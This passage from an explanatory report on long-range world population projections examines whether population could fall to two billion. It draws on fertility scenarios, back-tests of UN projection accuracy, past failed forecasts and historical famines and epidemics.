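With replacement at 2.1, a TFR of 1.5 makes each generation 1.5 divided by 2.1, or 71 per cent, as large as the one before. That leaves 51 per cent after two generations and 36 per cent after three. A period of t years contains t/G generations, where G is the average age at which women give birth, roughly 30. A population that starts at N₀ therefore shrinks to

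$$N(t) = N_0 \left(\frac{\text{TFR}}{2.1}\right)^{t/G}$$

To find when it reaches two billion, set N(t) to 2, with populations in billions, and solve for t:

$$t = G\,\frac{\ln(N_0/2)}{\ln(2.1/\text{TFR})}$$

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056. At a TFR of 1.5, the fall from that peak to two billion would take 30 × ln(9/2) / ln(2.1/1.5), or about 134 years, ending around 2190. At a TFR of 1.0 it would take about 61 years, until about 2117, and at 1.75 nearly 250 years, until about 2303.

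The formula leaves out population momentum, so it is useless over short periods. At a TFR of about 0.35, it gives a fall from 8.3 billion people to two billion in 24 years, but about 6.4 billion people would be alive in 2050 even if births had stopped in 2025. The formula becomes reliable only after fertility has been low for two or three generations.

It also leaves out increases in life expectancy. A population of constant size equals its yearly births multiplied by its life expectancy, so 20 million births a year sustain about 1.5 billion people if they live to 74 on average, or two billion if they live to 100. Finally, it uses one TFR for the whole world, although countries with higher fertility make up a growing share of the global population.

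### Scenarios with a fixed long-run fertility

In 2004 the United Nations extended its population projections from 2050 to 2300. UN demographers assumed that life expectancy would keep rising at a slowing pace, and chose fertility paths that *Dimensions of global population projections* describes as "all very close to replacement level". The long-run total fertility rate was 1.85 children per woman in the lowest path, replacement level in the medium and 2.35 in the highest. The medium path levelled off at about nine billion people because replacement fertility eventually holds any population constant.

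The results for 2300 ranged from 2.3 billion people to 36.4 billion, four times today's population. A difference of half a child per woman produced this range. Rennert and co-authors (2021), who needed population figures to 2300 to estimate the damage from carbon emissions, think the top figure is so high because fertility in that scenario stays high in every country at once.

Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013), in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, objected that even the UN's lowest TFR was well above what Europe had experienced for 30 years. Stuart Basten, who now publishes as Gietel-Basten, and his colleagues tried long-run TFRs from 0.75 to 2.5. They divided the world into 13 regions and moved each region's TFR in a straight line to the chosen level, by 2030 where fertility was already low and by 2050 elsewhere. Life expectancy rose by two years a decade up to a ceiling.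 With a ceiling of 100 years, they got these populations, in billions:

| Long-run TFR | 2050 | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 | Two billion reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.54 | 3.61 | 0.15 | Under 0.01 | About 2120 |
| 1.00 | 7.88 | 4.49 | 0.46 | 0.04 | About 2140 |
| 1.25 | 8.23 | 5.58 | 1.18 | 0.20 | About 2170 |
| 1.50 | 8.59 | 6.89 | 2.67 | 0.87 | About 2225 |
| 1.75 | 8.96 | 8.47 | 5.57 | 3.17 | After 2300 |
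| 2.00 | 9.34 | 10.36 | 10.86 | 10.17 | After 2300 |

The dates in the last column are interpolated between figures given at fifty-year intervals. Even if the whole world had moved to a TFR of 0.75, about the level of some large Chinese cities around 2000, it would have 7.5 billion people in 2050 and would not fall to two billion for another 70 years.

At a TFR of 1.5, the population would fall from 8.59 billion in 2050 to two billion in 130 years under the formula, but in about 175 years in the full projection. Momentum and longer lives account for most of the difference, and they matter mainly at the start. In the full projection, the population in 2100 is 80 per cent of its 2050 size, compared with 57 per cent under the formula. Over the three fifty-year periods from 2150 to 2300, it shrinks to 61, 58 and 56 per cent of its size at the start of each period.

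The date when world population falls to two billion depends much less on life expectancy than on fertility. At a TFR of 1.5, raising the ceiling on life expectancy from 90 to 120 years delays the fall by about 30 years, from roughly 2215 to 2245. Raising the TFR by 0.25 delays it by more than a century.

Éric Le Bourg, a biologist who studies ageing, argued in a letter to the journal that demographers should not publish unrealistic scenarios. He objected to a life expectancy of 120, and to a special case in which sub-Saharan Africa kept a TFR of 5 and reached 12 billion people by 2100. In reply, Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov defended the study of "not impossible" futures and pointed out that fertility determines the total whatever lifespan is assumed. Le Bourg is right that no continent could grow like that for long, because hunger and disease would raise death rates. But his examples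 all involve too many people or lives that are too long, and a shortage of land or food does not stop a population from shrinking.

### The chance of two billion by 2300

*Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) extended the UN's simulations to 2300 and so gives probabilities, which scenarios lack. The first version of the projections gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.66 to 2.23 for the world TFR in 2300. A panel of nine demographers thought the lower limit was too high, given how many countries were already below it, and suggested 1.2. Raftery and Ševčíková therefore added a random disturbance that moves fertility in every country in the same direction and accumulates over time. They also treated migration as uncertain and set upper and lower limits on each country's population density.

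*Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater 2023), an article for the American advocacy group Population Connection, reports a median projection of 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300. The 95 per cent interval for 2300 is 2.3 to 25.8 billion, and Rennert gives a 98 per cent interval of 1.7 to 33.9 billion. Since 2.5 per cent of the simulations fall below 2.3 billion and 1 per cent below 1.7 billion, the chance of a world population under two billion in 2300 is between 1 and 2.5 per cent in this model.

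That is probably too low. Raftery and Ševčíková began with the UN's 2019 data, and the UN has since lowered its projection for 2100 by about 0.7 billion. Nater notes that they also expected China's population to grow for another decade, when it had already peaked. Over three centuries, errors of that size matter far less than assumptions about very low fertility. Raftery and Ševčíková assumed that a world TFR of 1.2 would not last long, because it would cut the population by about 40 per cent per generation and by 98 per cent in two centuries. They thought it plausible that people would act "well before that point". The lower end of their interval therefore rests partly on a guess about how people would respond to population decline.

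The simulations also leave out the effects of climate change on death rates, so the 1 to 2.5 per cent reflects low fertility alone.

### KC's extension of the SSPs

Samir KC, a demographer at IIASA, has extended four of the five SSPs to 2300. He published a preprint in August 2026 and a journal version, which IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) summarises. Climate researchers already study sea-level rise, land use and long-lived infrastructure far beyond 2100, but the SSP populations they use end in 2100.

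KC keeps the SSPs' breakdown by country, age, sex and education. In each scenario, countries and educational groups gradually converge on a single life expectancy and a single TFR, which differs between scenarios. He omits SSP4 because it assumes lasting inequality between and within countries, which contradicts this convergence.

In SSP2, the central path, the world's population peaks around 2080 and is 2.4 per cent below that peak in 2100. It then falls another 58 per cent by 2300, to about 4.2 billion. SSP1 and SSP5, in which schooling expands quickly and fertility is low, both end near one billion, while SSP3, in which development stalls, ends above 15 billion. The largest projected population in 2300 is about 16 times the smallest, compared with less than twice in 2100.

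Some countries keep growing well into the next century. In SSP2, 23 countries, home to 28 per cent of the world's people in 2100, reach their peak population after that year, compared with 169 countries in SSP3.

Only the low paths fall to two billion before 2300. A population that falls from SSP1's 7.4 billion in 2100 to about one billion in 2300 would pass two billion around 2240. KC (2026) writes in *Humanity after the peak* that his central and lowest paths are "not extinction scenarios". SSP1 is the most hopeful path, so the population could fall to one billion without any disaster.

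These projections depend almost entirely on the long-run total fertility rate, which is 1.75 in SSP2. If that rate continued after 2300, the population would fall from 4.2 billion in 2300 to two billion in about 2420.

KC also ran SSP2 with long-run TFRs of 1.5 and 2.0, a quarter of a child per woman below and above the central path's 1.75. The generational formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the change phases in evenly between 2100 and 2200 and then lasts until 2300, it is equivalent to about five generations at the new level. The population in 2300 is then multiplied by (1.5/1.75)⁵, or 0.46, in the low case and by (2.0/1.75)⁵, or 1.95, in the high case. The central path's 4.2 billion would therefore become about two billion or about eight billion.

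The figure of 1.75 has a thin basis. It comes from a 2011 survey of demographers, and Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, suspect that the same experts would choose a lower number after another decade of falling birth rates. Raftery and Ševčíková's model gives a similar median TFR of 1.72 for 2250 and 2300. This may not be independent support, because the model extends a UN model that also estimates long-run fertility from countries that have had an upturn, so its estimate may also be too high.

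How soon the world reaches its long-run TFR matters too. Three projections with nearly the same level end up far apart:

| Projection | World reaches its long-run TFR | Long-run TFR | 2100 (billions) | 2300 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basten and colleagues, life expectancy up to 100 | 2050 | 1.75 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| KC, SSP2 | 2200 | 1.75 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Raftery and Ševčíková, median | About 2250 | 1.72 | 11.1 | 7.5 |

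According to Population Connection's *A world of 4 billion?*, some researchers would like the world's population to shrink to about four billion and propose a total fertility rate of 1.75 to get there. Based on figures from Basten and colleagues, the population would reach four billion around 2260 if the whole world were at 1.75 by 2050. On KC's slower path, it would get there shortly after 2300.

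### Whether fertility would stay low

All the low paths require the world's fertility to stay below replacement for centuries. SSP2 includes a partial recovery in countries such as South Korea, but not a return to 2.1 births per woman.

The best evidence for that exclusion is the record of completed families. Geruso and Spears count 27 countries with reliable data where average completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 among women born since 1950. It has not risen above 2 again in any of them. Japan's TFR has been below replacement for 50 years. Geruso and Spears see no force that would push fertility back to two, because couples choose the size of their own families without aiming for a national average.

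This is good evidence about the next few decades and much weaker evidence about 2200. Women born since 1950 who have finished having children span about one generation, while KC's extension covers nearly seven. The 27 countries are also not independent cases, because many are rich and went through the same changes in contraception, education and women's work at about the same time.

In 2011, 57 per cent of people in the European Union named two children as the ideal family size in general, and only 10 per cent of those aged 15 to 39 wanted one. With such preferences, fertility could recover if the obstacles to having children ease. But in Shanghai, registered residents surveyed in 2008 intended to have 1.07 children on average, although most couples could legally have had two. Basten and colleagues acknowledge that a government agency ran the survey and that people may have given the approved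 answer. In an earlier Chinese study, anonymous answers were up to half a child higher. Adding half a child would still leave Shanghai's average below 1.6.

Raftery and Ševčíková suppose that people would act once the decline became obvious. The pressure to do so would be strong, since Spears and colleagues calculate that a lasting world TFR of 1.2 would produce about 150 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. But so far, having a reason to raise fertility has not been enough to raise it. Japan has had the oldest population of any country for years without its fertility recovering, and governments that have paid for or promoted larger families have had little lasting effect.

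Spears and colleagues also examined what would happen if fertility recovered. They followed the UN's 2022 projection to 2100, then changed each country's birth rates by 3 per cent every five years until they reached a common low level. They then assumed that fertility would begin rising to replacement at a chosen date. If the rise begins in 2125, the population settles at about eight billion. If it begins in 2175, after a period of very low fertility, the population settles at between two and four billion.

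A recovery in fertility to replacement level stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. With a TFR of 1.66 before the recovery, each year of delay reduces the final population by 0.7 per cent, and a 30-year delay reduces it by 19 per cent. The world's population would generally settle below two billion only if fertility stayed low past 2175.

The population also declines later in these projections than in Basten and colleagues', because fertility converges slowly instead of reaching its target by 2050. At a TFR of 1.2, Spears and colleagues project that the population will fall to one billion in 2340 and halve in the next 40 years. Extrapolating backwards at the same pace puts two billion at around 2300, more than a century later than Basten and colleagues' date for a TFR of 1.25. Spears and colleagues also give 2370 as the date for one billion at a TFR of 1.4, but 2365 at 1.5. One of these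 dates must be wrong, because the population should decline more slowly at the higher TFR.

### Whether countries and groups would converge

KC's other large assumption is that all countries end up with the same fertility rate. If they didn't, the countries where women have more children would make up a growing share of the world's population and raise its average fertility.

If half the world has a TFR of 1.25 and half has 2.25, the average is 1.75. By the generational formula, the low half shrinks to about 3 per cent of its size in 200 years, while the high half grows by nearly 60 per cent. The total is then 81 per cent of the starting population, compared with 30 per cent if everyone had a TFR of 1.75. With a smaller gap, half at 1.5 and half at 2.0, the total is 41 per cent. The same starting average can therefore lead to very different populations, and the population ends up smaller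 if fertility rates converge.

Fertility is falling in nearly all the countries where it is still high, which supports projecting convergence. But countries with low fertility have not converged so far. South Korea's TFR is about half that of the United States, though both are rich. KC's assumption of exact convergence is a reasonable simplification for a central path, but it makes the smallest totals look more certain than they are.

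The same argument applies to groups within a country, such as the Amish or other strongly religious communities. If they keep having large families while everyone else has small ones, they should eventually become the majority and end the decline. Geruso and Spears reply that this would happen only if, for centuries, fertility in these groups stayed above replacement and most of their children remained members and had large families too.

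They doubt both. They write that high fertility once meant six children and now means about 2.5. When they divided India's population into 16 groups by education, region and religion, fertility was falling in every group and the gaps between groups were narrowing. As for children following their parents, they cite the economist Tom Vogl, who found that differences in family size between groups raise the TFR by only 4 per cent on average in populations where it is below 3. That would raise a TFR of 1.75 to 1.82. The population would still decline, but after 200 years it would be about 30 per cent larger than without the effect. They also cite a simulation by Warren, reported by Raftery and Ševčíková, in which a small group with very high fertility takes around seven centuries to have a major effect on the world total.

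Their reply is convincing for the period to 2300, except partly in Israel, where Jewish women's fertility has risen to 3.1. A group of ten million people with a TFR of 3 would grow to about 260 million by 2300 if no members left, but to only about 100 million if one in ten left in each generation. The larger figure would be about 6 per cent of the 4.2 billion in KC's central path, but a quarter of the one billion in SSP1.

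## How past projections have performed

The projections for 2050 could all be wrong together, because the teams behind them use the same method and start from nearly the same population. Older projections, however, can be checked against the population that followed. Since the late 1950s, the UN's medium projections of world population have usually come within about 5 per cent of the later figure, even 25 years ahead. For the two-billion claim to be right, the present projection for 2050 would have to be nearly five times the actual population.

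### How a back-test works

Demographers back-test a projection by comparing its total for some past year with the best estimate they now have for that year. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, did this for 12 sets of UN projections made between 1951 and 1988. He measured each miss as a percentage error:

$$\text{percentage error} = 100 \times \frac{\text{projected} - \text{observed}}{\text{observed}}$$

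A positive error means that the projection was too high. The average of the signed errors measures bias, and the average of their sizes measures how far off a typical projection was. If one projection is 10 per cent too high and another is 10 per cent too low, their bias is zero but their typical error is 10 per cent.

The "observed" population used to test a projection is also an estimate. Between 1951 and 1996 the UN revised its figure for the world's 1950 population 17 times, 13 of them upwards. Keilman used the newest data he had, so the errors he reports for early projections include errors in the starting counts that nobody knew about at the time. Comparing a projection with a later estimate also can't reveal an error they share, such as leaving out people whom every census has missed.

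Keilman followed each cohort to separate errors in the starting count from errors in the assumptions. Suppose a projection starts in 1950 with 5 per cent too many people aged 35 to 39, and has 7 per cent too many aged 40 to 44 in 1955. These are the same people, so 5 points of the error come from the starting count and 2 points from wrong death or migration rates from 1950 to 1955. Errors in the number of children born after the starting year come mainly from wrong birth rates.

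The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by a panel of American experts, compared UN and World Bank projections with later estimates for each country. Errors in the starting population accounted for at least 60 per cent of the bias in five-year projections but only about 10 per cent in 30-year ones. Over longer periods, wrong projections of births, deaths and migration caused most of the error. Misjudged fertility caused three to four times as much error as misjudged mortality, and misjudged migration caused at least as much as misjudged fertility.

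### Why national errors partly cancel

The error in the world total is the average of the national errors, weighted by each country's share of world population:

$$e_{\text{world}} = \sum_i w_i\, e_i$$

Suppose forecasters project 110 million people for one country and 93 million for another, and each turns out to have 100 million. The national errors are +10 and −7 per cent, but the error in the combined total is only +1.5 per cent. Errors in projected migration between the two countries cancel completely in that total.

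How much cancels depends on whether countries tend to miss in the same direction. For n regions of equal size, each with a typical error σ and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the typical error for the world is

$$\sigma_{\text{world}} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The National Research Council found a median correlation of 0.29 between the errors for seven world regions in the UN forecasts of 1950 to 1965, and 0.08 in those since 1970. If each region is typically off by 5 per cent, the world total is off by about 3.1 per cent with the older correlation and 2.3 per cent with the newer one. If the regional errors were perfectly correlated, as they nearly would be in a global catastrophe, the world error would be the full 5 per cent.

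Smaller errors for large countries also make world projections more accurate. Twenty-year projections were off by 19 per cent on average for countries with under a million people, but by only 4 per cent for those with 100 million or more, which hold about 60 per cent of the world's population.

Errors in births and deaths can also cancel out. In their 1958 projections, UN demographers expected 17 deaths per 1,000 people a year in the late 1980s, nearly twice the real rate, and overestimated the birth rate for those years by about 10 per 1,000. Because the two errors offset each other, the projected world population for 2000 was only 3.6 per cent too high. An accurate world total is therefore weaker evidence of sound assumptions than it looks.

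### How large the errors have been

For individual countries, the errors grow steadily with time. The National Research Council also calculated how a simple rule would have done, with each country's population continuing to grow at the rate of the previous five years:

| Years ahead | Average error of UN, World Bank and US Census Bureau projections | Average error if recent growth had continued |
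|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 14.5% |
| 25 | 14.2% | 18.9% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 22.6% |

The comparison favours the simple rule because its calculations start from corrected population figures that forecasters did not have. This probably explains why the rule was more accurate over five and ten years. Demographers did better over longer periods, but according to National Research Council figures, one country projection in ten was more than 30 per cent too high after 30 years, and another one in ten was more than 20 per cent too low.

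World projections were much more accurate. The UN's projections for 2000 made from 1958 onwards missed by 2.8 per cent on average and 7 per cent at worst. All were too high, mainly because fertility in several large countries fell faster than expected. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), a more recent check, found that most UN projections since 1968 had come within 1 or 2 per cent of the latest estimates, and none had missed by more than 5 per cent. The worst error is smaller in this check because the UN has since raised its estimate for 2000.

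Both checks leave out the UN's earliest projections, which were much less accurate. The United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980* lists the medium projections from 18 editions. The table below shows those made 22 to 32 years ahead, about as far ahead as 2050 is now. The later estimates come from Our World in Data for 1980, the UN's 2002 edition for 2000, and WPP 2024 for 2025, as given by StatisticsTimes.

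| Edition | Target year | Projected (billions) | Later estimate (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1980 | 3.28 | 4.44 | −26% |
| 1954 | 1980 | 3.63 | 4.44 | −18% |
| 1957 | 1980 | 4.22 | 4.44 | −5% |
| 1968 | 2000 | 6.49 | 6.07 | +7% |
| 1973 | 2000 | 6.25 | 6.07 | +3% |
| 1978 | 2000 | 6.20 | 6.07 | +2% |
| 1994 | 2025 | 8.29 | 8.23 | +1% |
| 1996 | 2025 | 8.04 | 8.23 | −2% |
| 1998 | 2025 | 7.82 | 8.23 | −5% |
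| 2000 | 2025 | 7.94 | 8.23 | −4% |
| 2002 | 2025 | 7.85 | 8.23 | −5% |

The 1951 projection was too low for two reasons. The UN had underestimated China's population by about 100 million, as the Chinese census of 1953 revealed. Its demographers had also assumed that birth and death rates would stay at their 1946 to 1948 levels, but death rates soon fell steeply in poor countries. The 1968 projection was too high largely because UN demographers overestimated India's annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points for fifteen years.

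In *The Accuracy of the United Nation's World Population Projections*, a longer version of his study, Keilman (1997) examined whether each new edition was more accurate than the last. Accuracy improved most between the 1958 and 1963 projections. Later gains were small, and some editions were less accurate than their predecessors. The National Research Council likewise found no significant improvement since the 1970s.

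Keilman also found that, in ten sets of projections covering 1950 to 1990, the UN overestimated the world death rate in every five-year period. The average overestimate was 1.0 death per 1,000 people in the first five years and 2.6 per 1,000 after 15 to 20 years. For the two-billion claim to be true, the UN would have to be underestimating future death rates by a far larger margin, and the actual rate would have to be about ten times the present one.

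### A 1980 projection against the world of 2025

In 1980 the UN projected 8.19 billion people for 2025. The current estimate for mid-2025 is 8.23 billion, so the projection was 0.5 per cent too low after 45 years.

Much of that precision was luck. According to Keilman's figures, the 1980 edition put world life expectancy in the late 1980s at 60.8 years, when it was actually 63.0, which made the projected population too small. The edition's average error for individual countries was already 12.9 per cent after 25 years, against about 1 per cent for the world.

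Long-range projections show the cancelling even more clearly. Pison (2019), in *How many humans tomorrow?*, compared the UN's first projections to 2100, which it published in 1981, with its 2019 edition:

| Region | 2100, as projected in 1981 (billions) | 2100, as projected in 2019 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Asia | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Latin America | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| World | 10.5 | 10.9 |

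Africa's figure almost doubled and Latin America's fell by 43 per cent, but the world total rose by only 4 per cent. The 1981 projections assumed that fertility in every country would end up at about 2.1 children per woman, rising to that level where it was lower. Instead, fertility stayed well below 2.1 in many rich countries, fell unexpectedly fast in much of Asia and Latin America, and fell more slowly than expected in tropical Africa.

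### How African fertility raised the projections

UN demographers missed two sharp drops in fertility, which the National Research Council places in China around 1970 and in China, Bangladesh and India around 1990. As evidence of the later drop came in, the UN cut its projection of the world's 2025 population from 8.50 billion in the 1990 edition to 7.82 billion in the 1998 edition. The correction went too far, since the 1990 figure was 3 per cent too high and the 1998 figure was 5 per cent too low.

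One reason was that fertility fell more slowly than expected in tropical Africa. UN demographers had expected African fertility to start falling later than in Asia and Latin America but then to fall at a similar pace, as it did in North and Southern Africa. If fertility falls by 0.1 children per woman a year, it takes 20 years to go from six children per woman to four. At half that pace it takes 40 years, and the extra girls born in that time become mothers themselves.

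The National Research Council warned in 2000 that fertility might fall more slowly in the countries where it was still high, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, because it had stayed high there the longest. Changes in mortality in Africa also added to the error. Pison notes that life expectancy there began to rise again fairly quickly after the worst years of the AIDS epidemic.

The revisions also raised the UN's projected world population for 2050, from 8.92 billion in the 2002 edition to 9.7 billion now. Africa's projections have fallen at times as well as risen. Pison reports that in 2019 the UN cut Africa's projected population for 2100 by 187 million, or 4 per cent, and Our World in Data notes that the UN lowered its projections for Africa again in WPP 2024.

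This history is a reason for caution about economists' current forecasts of an early peak. In the 1990s, too, fertility had just fallen faster than the UN expected, and the lower projections that followed turned out to be too low. The economists may be right this time, since fertility is now falling in Africa as well, but a recent unexpectedly fast decline is poor evidence that fertility will keep falling faster than projected.

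### The 1930s forecasts of depopulation

In the early 1930s, women in England and Wales were having about 1.7 children each. The demographer Enid Charles, who wrote *The Twilight of Parenthood* (1934), projected how such low birth rates would affect a population of 40.6 million. In one of her projections, the population grew to 43 million by 1975 and then fell to 33.6 million by 2035. In another, it fell to about 19 million by 2035. Some critics called the higher projection too optimistic.

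Fears of depopulation continued after the Second World War. In *Population of England* (1945), the Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that England and Wales might have only 14 million people within a century unless interwar trends reversed.

Fertility climbed to about 2.9 children per woman in 1964, as some couples had the children they had put off during the Depression and the war and later generations married younger. By 1975 England and Wales had around 49 million people, about 6 million more than in Charles's higher projection. The Centre for Social Justice's *"Death Day" marks new era as deaths set to overtake births*, a British think tank's analysis of official projections, gives a population of about 62 million for mid-2025. That is nearly twice Charles's higher figure for 2035 and more than three times her lower one.

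The baby boom explains only part of the difference. Fertility has been below 2.1 children per woman since 1972, according to the University of Bath's *Fears about falling birthrate in England and Wales are misplaced*, and in 2021 it was 1.61, lower than in Charles's day. The population kept growing because the baby boom had increased the number of women of childbearing age, people lived longer and immigrants arrived. The think tank expects deaths to overtake births only from July 2026, about ninety years after Charles made her calculations.

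Charles was right about the effects of lasting low fertility, but wrong to use the rates of a few bad years to project a century ahead. Immigration helped prevent the decline she projected, but it can't do that for the world as a whole, so her error is weaker evidence against projections to 2300 than it seems. Her work is more relevant to the claim about 2050. Even in her projection of 19 million, a steeper decline than any that took place, the population took a hundred years to halve, whereas the world's population would have to fall by three-quarters in 24 years to reach two billion by 2050.

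### Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known failed forecast of deaths. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes governments began. Several hundred million deaths would have been around a tenth of the 3.5 billion people then alive.

Famines killed far fewer people than that in the 1970s. The UN counts about 21 million famine deaths from 1950 to 2023. By Keilman's figures, world life expectancy rose from 55.9 years in the late 1960s to 59.7 in the late 1970s. Even the UN's 1968 edition, which assumed steady progress, had projected only 58.1 for the late 1970s.

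Ehrlich overlooked how quickly food production could grow. New varieties of wheat and rice, together with fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests across much of Asia. Some of his defenders say that warnings like his helped prevent the disaster, but this is hard to reconcile with his book's claim that no programme could prevent it. Malnutrition also kills many people outside famines by making illnesses more deadly, but those deaths are already included in the death rate, which was falling.

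The forecast's failure is clear because it gave a date, unlike the computer scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), whose collapses mostly come in this century. The failure shows that a confident expert can mistake a real danger, in this case rapid population growth in countries short of food, for an unavoidable outcome. It doesn't prove that later forecasts of mass death are wrong.

### Errors in the starting population

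For most countries, the population count a projection starts from is off by a few per cent. The National Research Council found an average error of about 3 per cent, and most sets of projections had between five and eight countries where the error was at least 20 per cent. The largest surprise was Nigeria's 1991 census, which counted 88 million people when demographers had expected 123 million. That gap of 35 million was less than 1 per cent of the world's population.

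Censuses also miss people. An independent check found that Bangladesh's 2011 census missed 4 per cent of the population, according to Data for India's *Population projections and their track record*. India's official projections still start from its 2011 census and were meant to last only until 2021.

New counts can make a projection look worse than it was. The Overpopulation Project's *World population revised upwards again*, from a group that campaigns for smaller populations, criticises the UN for projecting growth of 144 million between mid-2022 and mid-2024 and being wrong by 30 per cent. The 2024 total was about 43 million higher than the UN had projected, a gap of 0.5 per cent of the world's population. But WPP 2024 has the population growing by about 70 million a year, much as the UN had expected two years earlier. Most of the gap must therefore come from a higher estimate of the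 2022 population.

A 2025 study suggested a far larger undercount. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, researchers in Finland, tested five gridded population datasets, which estimate how many people live in each small square of a map. They compared the datasets with counts of people displaced by dam projects in 307 rural areas of 35 countries. Dam builders usually count these people carefully because they owe them compensation. The datasets showed 53 to 84 per cent fewer people than the counts. If the shortfall were similar across all rural areas, the world would have billions more people than the UN estimates.

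Demographers who responded to the study agreed that rural data need improving, but thought it extremely unlikely that billions of people had been missed. For that to happen, decades of censuses, surveys and registers would all have to share the same enormous error. The UN doesn't calculate national totals from grids. Gridded datasets generally spread census totals across a map, so they can put too few people in a river valley and too many in a nearby town without changing the national figure. Reservoir sites are also an unusual sample, and the prospect of compensation gives people a reason to register there.

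If the researchers in Finland were right, the population would have to fall even further to drop below two billion by 2050. For a counting error to make the claim more plausible, today's estimate would have to be billions too high. Nigeria's 1991 census shows that overestimates happen, but nobody has found a global one anywhere near that large.

### The claim beside the record

If the world had two billion people in 2050, its population would be 79 per cent below the UN's medium projection of 9.7 billion. The projection would be 385 per cent too high by Keilman's formula, which divides the error by the observed figure.

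The UN's largest overestimate in the table of 22- to 32-year projections was 7 per cent. If the present projection for 2050 were too high by the same percentage, the population that year would be about 9.1 billion. The UN's largest error in either direction was in its 1951 projection, which was 26 per cent too low. If the present projection were 26 per cent too high, the world would still have 7.7 billion people in 2050.

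A National Research Council panel estimated how uncertain the UN's projection for 2050 was by simulating 10,000 possible futures with errors similar to those in four sets of UN country projections from 1973 to 1994. The UN's medium projection for 2050 was then 8.9 billion, and the panel's 95 per cent interval ran from 7.9 to 10.9 billion. The UN's current projection for 2050 is within that range. The world's population fell between 2030 and 2050 in only 9 of the 10,000 simulations.

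AIDS is the closest thing in this record to a deadly shock that forecasters failed to foresee. The UN and the World Bank projected life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa almost five years too high over 20 years, partly because of the epidemic. Yet as of 2000, the population had not shrunk in any of the worst-affected countries. Newer models handle the disease better. *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) tested a model fitted to data up to 2010 by projecting the next five years. Only Swaziland's population fell outside the 90 per cent interval, though five years is a short test.

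The back-tests, like the UN's prediction intervals, are based on the years since 1950, so they can't show the likelihood of a disaster worse than any in that period. The National Research Council's panel excluded events such as a global nuclear war or a collision with a large comet, and noted that planning based on projections would hardly matter if one happened.

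## What past epidemics, famines and wars did to population

UN demographers fit their models to data from 1950 onward, but the deadliest known crises came earlier. For the two-billion claim to be true, the world would have to lose 76 per cent of its people in 24 years. Some regions have lost people that fast, but the world as a whole has never come close.

### Counting excess deaths and lost births

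In a famine or epidemic, many people die without a doctor recording the cause. Demographers therefore usually estimate excess deaths by taking the total number of deaths and subtracting the number they would have expected without the crisis.

The Chinese province of Shandong shows how this works. It was part of the famine of 1959–61, which followed the Great Leap Forward, the government's attempt to industrialise a farming country within a few years. *Nutrition deficiency increases the risk of stomach cancer mortality*, a medical study of one county there, gives the province's deaths per 1,000 people:

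| | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 12.4 |
| Excess over the 1956–58 average | | | | 5.9 | 11.3 | 6.1 | |

The death rate averaged 12.3 per 1,000 people in 1956–58, so excess deaths over the three famine years add up to 23 per 1,000, or 2.3 per cent of the population.

Hungry people also have fewer children. China's birth rate fell from 35 to 20 per 1,000 during the famine, according to *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, a study of people exposed to famine before birth. Three years at the lower rate would mean 45 fewer births per 1,000 people (15 a year), nearly twice Shandong's excess deaths, though the rate was probably not at its lowest throughout. Lost births make the population smaller, but counting them as deaths inflates the death toll.

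The result depends heavily on the expected death rate. Shandong's death rate had fallen to 9.9 per 1,000 by 1966, and using that as the expected rate would raise the excess from 23 to 30 per 1,000. Missing records could matter even more. If officials recorded every death before the famine but missed a fifth of those during it, the excess would be 38 per 1,000.

Estimates of deaths in China's famine vary for the same reasons. *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*, a paper on the children of Holocaust survivors that compares several disasters, gives a range of 16 to 30 million. China had about 650 million people, so the famine killed between 2.5 and 4.6 per cent of its population and at most 1 per cent of the world's. The UN counts 20.6 million deaths in all famines since 1950, so its figure for China must be well below 30 million.

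The average death rate during the famine was above 3 per cent a year in Anhui, Guizhou and Sichuan, according to *CEOs' early-life disaster experience and corporate earnings quality*. Death rates returned to their earlier level over the next three years. At today's birth rate, the two-billion claim requires a death rate of 7.5 per cent, more than twice as high, for the whole world every year until 2050.

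### The Black Death

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, spread across Europe between 1347 and 1352. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the death toll at about 40 per cent of the population, based on records from 274 places. Estimates of the number of deaths range from 25 million to more than 50 million, according to *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague*.

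Medieval Europe had no nationwide death registers, so historians work from wills, tax lists, parish records, chronicles and tombstones. Most surviving records come from a few regions, such as Italy and England, and historians have often assumed that places without records suffered as badly as those with them.

Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, tested that assumption with pollen. If half the farm workers in a region died, the survivors would sow less grain, and less cereal pollen would settle in nearby lakes and wetlands. The researchers compared 1,634 samples from 261 sites, covering the century before the plague and the century after it. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia it held steady or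 increased.

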